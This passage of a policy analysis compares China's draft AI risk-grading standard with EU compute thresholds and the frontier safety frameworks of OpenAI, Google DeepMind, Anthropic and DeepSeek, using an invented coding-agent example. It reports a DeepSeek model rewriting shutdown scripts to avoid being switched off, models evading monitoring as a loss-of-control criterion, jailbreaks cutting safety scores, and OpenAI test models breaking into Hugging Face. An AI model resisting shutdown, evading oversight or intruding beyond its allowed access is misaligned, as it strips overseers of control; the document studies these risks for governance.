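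On 15 July 2026, TC260's secretariat published a draft national standard that turns the scale into a procedure. China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes how it works. The developer or operator of an application would:

1. Classify the application by its scenario (such as finance or education), its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something by itself) and its intelligence.
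2. Assess how probable the risks are and how severe their effects would be. An appendix lists risks to cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and ethics, and includes derivative risks.
3. Assign one of the five levels, with the highest and strictest result deciding the overall grade.

Among the three attributes in step 1, the draft has type of task where the framework has scale of use. Scale could still affect the grade in step 2, because a fault that reaches more people does more harm. But an assessor following the draft could overlook scale, which the framework requires assessors to consider from the start.

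Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*, an entry in an online policy tracker, lists the draft as in consultation until 13 September 2027. China Briefing gives the same date and calls the 14-month period unusually long. The year may be an error, since 13 September 2026 would be exactly 60 days after publication, a common consultation period for Chinese national standards. Even if comments closed in 2026, TC260 would have to revise the draft and get it approved. Until it is approved, grading under the draft is useful practice for a company, but the grade isn't evidence of compliance with a standard.

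### The EU's computing threshold

The EU AI Act reserves its closest scrutiny for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" that can create systemic risk. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations.

As a common rule of thumb, training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the provider would have to notify the European Commission.

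The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A provider can therefore argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's abilities and its number of users. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This criterion is the closest equivalent in the EU's rules for models to the Chinese factor of scale.

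Neither the computing threshold nor the Act's definition of systemic risk puts a figure on deaths or damage.

### OpenAI's tiers and harm figures

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does give figures. It counts as systemic any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The figures come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That law counts serious injuries along with deaths, so an incident that killed 20 people and badly injured 200 would exceed its threshold but not OpenAI's. However, OpenAI introduces its figures with "including", so its definition could still cover such an incident.

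OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has a much higher bar. Its April 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The two sets of figures differ by a factor of roughly a hundred, so "OpenAI's threshold" is ambiguous without the name of the document.

These figures describe harm, which nobody can measure before release. OpenAI tests instead for abilities that could lead to it, and sorts them into three tiers:

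| | Cyber offence | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1** | Help no better than public sources, or material help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over public information, or minor help for experts | Completes complex tasks, but less well than an expert; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| **Tier 2** | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Works about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade detection |
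| **Tier 3** | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat when connected to equipment | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading control |

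OpenAI considers a model's tier and safeguards together, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so no tier automatically blocks a release. If a model reaches Tier 2 for cyber offence, OpenAI might still release it with strong monitoring, while a Tier 1 model would need much less monitoring.

### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's levels

Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level as one at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of its framework added tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is "significant" but not severe. So far only two areas have a tracked level: CBRN, and stealth and situational awareness.

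DeepMind's two CBRN levels both concern attackers with low to medium resources, but differ in how much harm the model's help could lead to. For cyberattacks there is only a critical level, which a model reaches when its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale". DeepMind measures this added harm against a world without generative AI, so a new model can't stay below the level just because earlier models were already dangerous.

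For a critical level, DeepMind also recommends how well to protect the model's weights. It recommends stronger protection for models that automate AI research than for models that help with cyberattacks. It reasons that defenders could use AI to limit the damage from a stolen hacking model, whereas a thief with a stolen research model and enough computing power could soon build something far more capable.

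DeepMind tests a model before its first public release. It sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels to leave a margin for error. It retests a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. More users alone don't trigger a new capability assessment, but incidents after release can lead DeepMind to revise its view of the remaining risk.

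Of the four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, the one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings is closest to the Chinese method, because it depends partly on where the model is used.

### Applications in use and models before release

The main difference is that TC260's scale grades an application in use, while the developers' thresholds mostly measure a model's abilities before it has any users.

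Western developers also consider scale, but at a later step. Once a model reaches one of DeepMind's levels, the company considers the size of the release when it judges the remaining risk, and it may count a small private release as much safer than a public one. If the model reaches no level, DeepMind treats the risk as acceptable however many people will use it. In the Chinese method, wide use can raise an application's grade even if its model has no unusual abilities.

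One of DeepMind's thresholds doesn't fit this pattern. A model reaches the first critical level for AI research when its use has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. DeepMind says it may use information about its own progress to assess whether a model has reached this level.

The difference also does not follow national borders exactly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and recommends predicting a model's abilities before development and assessing its safety before release. A Chinese developer could therefore grade its product on TC260's scale and test the underlying model against red lines. The red-line result would be much easier to compare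 with a Western threshold.

### Worked example: a widely used coding agent

The product and results in the following example are invented. A company trained a model and offers a coding agent built on it to four million programmers, some of whom maintain payment systems at banks. The agent writes software and runs commands for hours without asking permission.

A Chinese assessor who follows the draft standard first records the scenario (software development, including finance), the task (generating code and acting on it) and the intelligence (high autonomy). The assessor then identifies three risks and judges the level of each:

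| Risk | Probability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a small firm's files | High | Limited | General |
| An infected plugin steals customers' login details | Medium | Serious | Relatively serious |
| Many banks install the same faulty code, and payments stop for a day | Low | Very serious | Major |

The overall grade is the strictest of the three results, which here is "major", the fourth of the five levels. Averaging the three would have given "relatively serious". A rare disaster can therefore set the grade for a product that usually causes only small problems.

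For the Western assessment, the company tests the model before release:

- **Cyber offence.** The model explains known attacks and corrects attack code, but can't complete an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. This is OpenAI's Tier 1.
- **CBRN.** It adds little to what a search engine provides, which is also Tier 1.
- **Loss of control.** It completes whole software projects about as well as an expert. When testers ask it to hide a flaw, however, monitoring catches it almost every time. Its skill fits Tier 2 and its poor concealment fits Tier 1.

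OpenAI describes Tier 2 as combining expert work with the ability to evade detection, so this model falls between tiers. Under DeepMind's framework, the model reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level, because it can't get round basic oversight and wouldn't add severe harm through misuse. DeepMind would therefore consider it acceptable for release.

The same product is near the top of the Chinese scale and near the bottom of the Western ones, though neither assessor has made a mistake. The payment failure would come from ordinary errors that spread widely, and no test of dangerous abilities would find it. Even if the losses passed OpenAI's figure of $1 billion, the failure would fit none of OpenAI's four risk categories, because it would involve no attack on the banks and no loss of control of the model.

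Changing one fact at a time shows where each result comes from:

| Change | Chinese grade | Western result |
|---|---|---|
| Only 400 hobbyists use the agent, for personal websites | Falls | Same |
| A person has to approve every command | Probably falls | Same abilities, but better safeguards |
| The company swaps in a model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems | Probably rises | Cyber offence rises to Tier 3 |
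| Only 20 trusted testers have the stronger model | Could be low | Still Tier 3, though the small release reduces the remaining risk |

In the last row, the difference is reversed. A Chinese assessor would rate the risk as low because the product has almost no users, while a Western assessor would rate it as high because the model could do enormous damage if someone stole it. A company that wants to reuse its assessment work in both systems should therefore record the model's test results separately from the facts about each product.

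### Objections to grading applications

Words such as "considerable" and "major" are open to interpretation, so two assessors could reasonably put the same coding agent on different levels. It can be argued that no single set of figures would suit both a bank and a hospital, and that the detail therefore belongs in standards for each sector. According to China Briefing, TC260 invited participants in July 2026 to draft application security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. The argument is a good one if those documents give clear examples of each level, but until they do, a grade means little unless the assessor explains it.

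Companies also have an incentive to grade their own products leniently. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CCTV News that the assessment system combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and reviews by regulators, and that testing should continue as the technology and its uses change. Continued testing is particularly important for the Chinese method because an application can move up a level simply by becoming popular.

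Some dangers also appear before there is an application to grade. OpenAI's models were being tested and had no customers when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The draft standard is for developers and operators of applications, so a laboratory might have nothing to grade at that stage. The framework covers model behaviour in its inherent risks and its guidelines for research and development, but neither part is a severity scale.

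Grading by application can also miss risks that build up across products. Suppose a thousand small companies each build a harmless-looking tool on the same model. Each tool might deserve a low risk grade, but one hidden flaw in the model could make them all fail at once. An assessment of the model would be more likely to catch this risk if the testers looked for flaws as well as dangerous capabilities.

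### Objections to capability thresholds

Western thresholds can also be vague. The analysis in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that DeepMind's two CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the framework doesn't explain how the two differ in practice.

The phrase "expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous, because "severe" could describe either the expected harm or the event that causes it. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, rises by 10 deaths a year. That increase might not count as severe, but the attack itself surely would.

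The problem extends beyond one company. An update on risk management from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or linking them to capabilities. It added that many thresholds are only implicit in companies' actions, such as restricting access or delaying a release, and aren't based on measurable evidence of harm.

DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. Caution can make up for some of this subjectivity. OpenAI, for example, says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, but outsiders still have to trust the company's judgement about what it can rule out.

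Benchmark scores would be more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists xAI as setting thresholds by scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can easily check a score, but the choice of threshold is still subjective unless someone shows, for example, that a model scoring 70% on a hacking test poses a real danger and one scoring 60% doesn't.

DeepMind's final decision on a release also depends on its competitors. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable because holding back a model protects few people if attackers can use a similar one. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them, and companies accept more risk from models above the same capability level.

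## Whether the categories are used in practice

Evidence that a risk category affects what companies do can come from a technical standard that adopts it, a test that measures it, a company policy organised around it, or a regulator that punishes firms for ignoring it. All of these can mislead. If a bank began checking its chatbot for invented answers in 2023, before the framework was published, and still does so, those checks match TC260's entry on hallucination, but the framework didn't cause them. The case for influence is stronger when the framework came first and the later text shares a feature with it that is hard to explain any other way.

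### From framework to standard

In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System". Sheehan and Singer describe it as a map of the existing and future technical standards needed to implement the framework. A drafting group can then turn a broad countermeasure into a standard with requirements that a company can check, and a regulator can make that standard mandatory or use it in inspections.

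Their example of a finished standard is the labelling of AI-generated content. TC260 warned in entry 3.2.1(b) of version 1.0 about AI output that confuses facts and misleads users. Since 1 September 2025, a Chinese regulation and a mandatory national standard have required labels. An AI-generated picture, for instance, may need a visible notice as well as a hidden record in the file's metadata.

The timing makes this weaker evidence than it looks. China had required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023, and the CAC published its draft of the new regulation on 14 September 2024, five days after TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework. The CAC must already have been working on the draft, so the framework probably described a policy in progress.

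Risk grading is a better example because the framework came first and a later draft standard uses its scale. TC260 introduced the five-level scale in version 2.0 of the framework, invited organisations to help write a grading standard ten days later, and published a draft in July 2026. No company has to follow the draft yet.

### The list that chatbot providers test against

The most detailed Chinese list in everyday use is TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which dates from February 2024, before the framework. It sorts the 31 risks that Zeng and colleagues describe into five categories. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Providers use these requirements for the safety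 assessment that a public chatbot needs before launch.

A planned safety benchmark may follow the same list. In July 2026, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's 2024 document, though Chen doesn't say where the list comes from.

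The centre plans to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine automated attacks with human checks to look for hallucination, data leaks and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A good score would be useful evidence on several inherent risks in 3.0. It would probably be little evidence on weapons or loss of control, since neither is among the six areas.

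TC260 doesn't run this benchmark. The ministry has its own AI standards committee, which published a guide to AI safety standards for industry in July 2025, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT also reports that Chinese industry has no agreed safety benchmark and that different institutions' results are hard to compare. A company's reference to "the Chinese safety test" is therefore ambiguous unless the company names the body that wrote the test.

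### Binding rules and risks that remain on paper

| Risk | How far it has got in China |
|---|---|
| **Illegal or politically sensitive content** | Binding rules, assessment before launch and enforcement campaigns |
| **Unlabelled AI content** | Binding regulation and mandatory standard since September 2025 |
| **Misuse of personal data** | Binding data protection law |
| **Emotional dependence on AI companions** | Draft regulation by January 2026 |
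| **Agents acting beyond their users' decisions** | Government guidelines of May 2026 |
| **CBRN misuse of AI** | Framework entries and voluntary testing |
| **Lost demand for labour** | Framework entries |

CAICT's account of Chinese regulation in January 2026 mentions no AI rule specifically on weapons or job losses. General law still applies, so building a chemical weapon is a crime in China whether or not AI is used.

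CAICT also says that companies assessing the effects of their AI can hardly calculate the probability that it will displace workers or help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. This may help explain the gap, since inspectors can at least count unlabelled videos.

Binding rules don't guarantee that behaviour changes either. The CAC ran enforcement campaigns in 2025 against AI misuse and problems with platform algorithms, yet CAICT found that many AI-generated videos on short-video platforms still had no label. Tools for detecting hidden marks are inaccurate and expensive, and metadata tends to disappear when someone compresses or edits a file or posts it on another platform. CAICT was writing only a few months after the labelling rules took effect, so compliance may have improved since.

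Voluntary commitments cover some of the risks that binding rules leave out. CAICT drafted AI safety commitments that 22 companies had signed by January 2026. In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of their practice under six headings: risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. The headings cover some of the same subjects as TC260's framework but don't follow its three families of risk.

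### A Chinese framework for severe risks

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI organised their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework around severe risks, with red lines for unacceptable outcomes. In a July 2025 technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory used the first version to test models in seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
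- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled automated AI research
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The last four are all ways people might lose control of AI, so the list corresponds closely to the EU's four risks. It has no nuclear or radiological category. It also leaves out unemployment, chip supplies and ideological security, which TC260's framework includes. A developer could use both Chinese frameworks without much duplication, because TC260's covers a far wider range of harms and the other defines when a severe risk becomes unacceptable.

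Concordia AI has since tested a DeepSeek model in similar areas. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

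The model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the strongest open-weight models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help with laboratory troubleshooting.

The model's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails (the filters a provider adds around a model) and in 12% with them. TC260 describes the same behaviour in Box 1 of Framework 3.0. Concordia AI advises caution about the result because the model often identified the situation as a test.

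### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, about a week after that assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk in the Transparency Center on its website, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The title, *DeepSeek AI 系统性风险管理政策摘要*, means "summary of DeepSeek's AI systemic risk management policy". The policy covers four areas:

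| DeepSeek's area | EU Code | Nearest TC260 entries |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | Cyber offence | 2.2.3(a) in 3.0, on the spread of attack capabilities |
| **Chemical and biological risks** | CBRN, which also includes nuclear and radiological risks | Weapons entries in 1.0 and 2.0, which also include nuclear weapons and missiles |
| **Harmful manipulation** | Harmful manipulation | 3.2.3(b) in 1.0, on cognitive warfare |
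| **Loss of control** | Loss of control | 2.1.1(d) and the derivative risk in 3.0 |

DeepSeek offers its models in two ways, as an online service and as weights that anyone can download. Each needs its own approval, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website may not qualify for download. For the download decision, DeepSeek compares the model in each risk area with the best open-weight model and with the leading models that other companies offer only through controlled access:

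| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| **L2** | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| **L3** | At or above the leading closed models | Analysis showing a recorded safety margin below the red line, and approval by the committee |

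When DeepSeek plans to release a model for download, it tests the model without the guardrails of its online service (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Those guardrails run on DeepSeek's servers and don't come with the weights. In Concordia AI's tests, adaptive jailbreaks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points.

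If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技). ChinaTechNews adds that the staff who evaluate safety must be independent of those who manage releases.

The tiers are relative, so a model can change tier while its abilities stay the same. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 70 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 85. A DeepSeek model that scores 75 is in L2. If a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 80, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. Each open release therefore makes the next one easier to approve, as it does under Google DeepMind's allowance for what competitors already offer.

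Red lines could counter this because they don't depend on competitors, but DeepSeek requires the full analysis only from L2 upwards. It also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis for its most capable models. Outsiders would therefore struggle to check whether a safety margin was adequate.

The tiers can also miss bad behaviour in a model of modest ability. Going by Concordia AI's results, the model that rewrote its shutdown scripts would apparently be in L1 in every area. DeepSeek tests a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and 刘 reports that the policy distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is inclined to. So the ordinary assessment could still stop the release even though the tier by itself wouldn't.

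The policy is too new for anyone to know how DeepSeek will apply it. DeepSeek has promised to state in the documentation for future releases which risks it evaluated and why it chose to publish, so its next model will provide the first evidence.

### Why DeepSeek's list resembles the EU's

DeepSeek's policy may show this resemblance because the company is preparing for EU rules, following Chinese guidance, or drawing on research that developers in both places share. Different features of the policy support different explanations.

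| Feature of DeepSeek's policy | Where else it appears |
|---|---|
| "Systemic risk" as the name for the whole subject | EU AI Act and Code |
| Loss of control as being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | EU Code, in almost the same words |
| Risk that depends on abilities, tendencies and circumstances of use | EU Code, in its list of sources of risk |
| Chemical and biological risks without nuclear ones | Anthropic's thresholds, Meta's framework and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests |
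| Red lines | The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework |
| An ethics committee with at least seven members | China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology |

The wording of DeepSeek's policy is the best evidence of European influence. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that the policy covers risks from models' "high-impact" dual-use capabilities, and "high-impact capabilities" is the AI Act's term. DeepSeek also has a practical reason to use the Act's terms, since the Act's duties don't depend on signing the Code.

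But DeepSeek didn't give EU law as its reason in the opening statement quoted in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. It said a growing body of research suggested that frontier models might already be capable of causing systemic consequences, usually called "systemic risks" or "frontier risks". The statement favours the shared-research explanation, though a company preparing for EU rules could also have written it.

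Research and policy ideas also moved between China and the West before the Code existed. In January 2025, six months before the EU published the Code, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described growing concern about risk alongside advances by Chinese and American developers. CAICT uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example of how a company can decide which frontier risks to accept.

Chinese rules explain DeepSeek's committee better than they explain the four areas. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons. The 2023 ethics rules set the same minimum, but they come from the science ministry and other bodies, not from TC260. TC260's concern about open-source models might have encouraged DeepSeek to assess downloads separately, but any developer that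 publishes weights has an obvious reason to do that.

The explanations could also be true together. DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. In 2026 the EU's AI Office selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. European ideas could therefore have reached DeepSeek through a Chinese partner. A record of how DeepSeek drafted the policy, or a submission to the AI Office, would be better evidence than the resemblance.

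DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, uses categories close to the EU's in its policy. This doesn't establish that other Chinese developers do the same, or that TC260's entries mean the same as the Code's.

### Domestic regulators or foreign governments

If TC260 wrote the framework mainly for foreign governments, its entries on catastrophic risk might serve diplomacy and have little effect in China. They are more likely to become standards if TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese officials and companies.

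Sheehan and Singer give evidence for both readings of 2.0. The stated aim of implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, the official English translations, and 2.0's call for countries to share information about AI threats all suggest a foreign audience.

However, TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, an event for a domestic audience. At the UN General Assembly the following week, China presented a different initiative, on international cooperation in using AI. TC260 also asked sector regulators to adapt the grading system to their own fields, which would be of little interest to foreign diplomats. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly domestic and that its international role is to lead by example.

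Sheehan and Singer base their argument partly on the framework's record of producing Chinese standards. The labelling rules are weak evidence of that record. The grading standard is better evidence, but TC260 published a draft of it only after they had written their article.

Version 3.0 adds to the evidence of domestic use. TC260 released it during Cybersecurity Week again. CCTV News reports that, under this version, government bodies are to improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies are to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, said that industry bodies could collect cases, share incident reports and help develop standards.

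Li Yangchun told CCTV News that China's approach offers a practical reference for AI safety governance worldwide, and he stressed helping developing countries build their AI capacity. A ministry in one of those countries might copy the risk categories without the Chinese standards that put them into practice, so a matching category name there would be even weaker evidence that the duties match.

The framework's intended audience doesn't show whether the authorities mean what it says, since officials can be sincere in a document written for foreigners and can ignore one written for themselves. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice, but thought the growing technical detail might give substance to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic. A standard that set a test and a pass mark for CBRN misuse or loss of control,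 as TC260 has done for banned content, would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than another entry in the framework.
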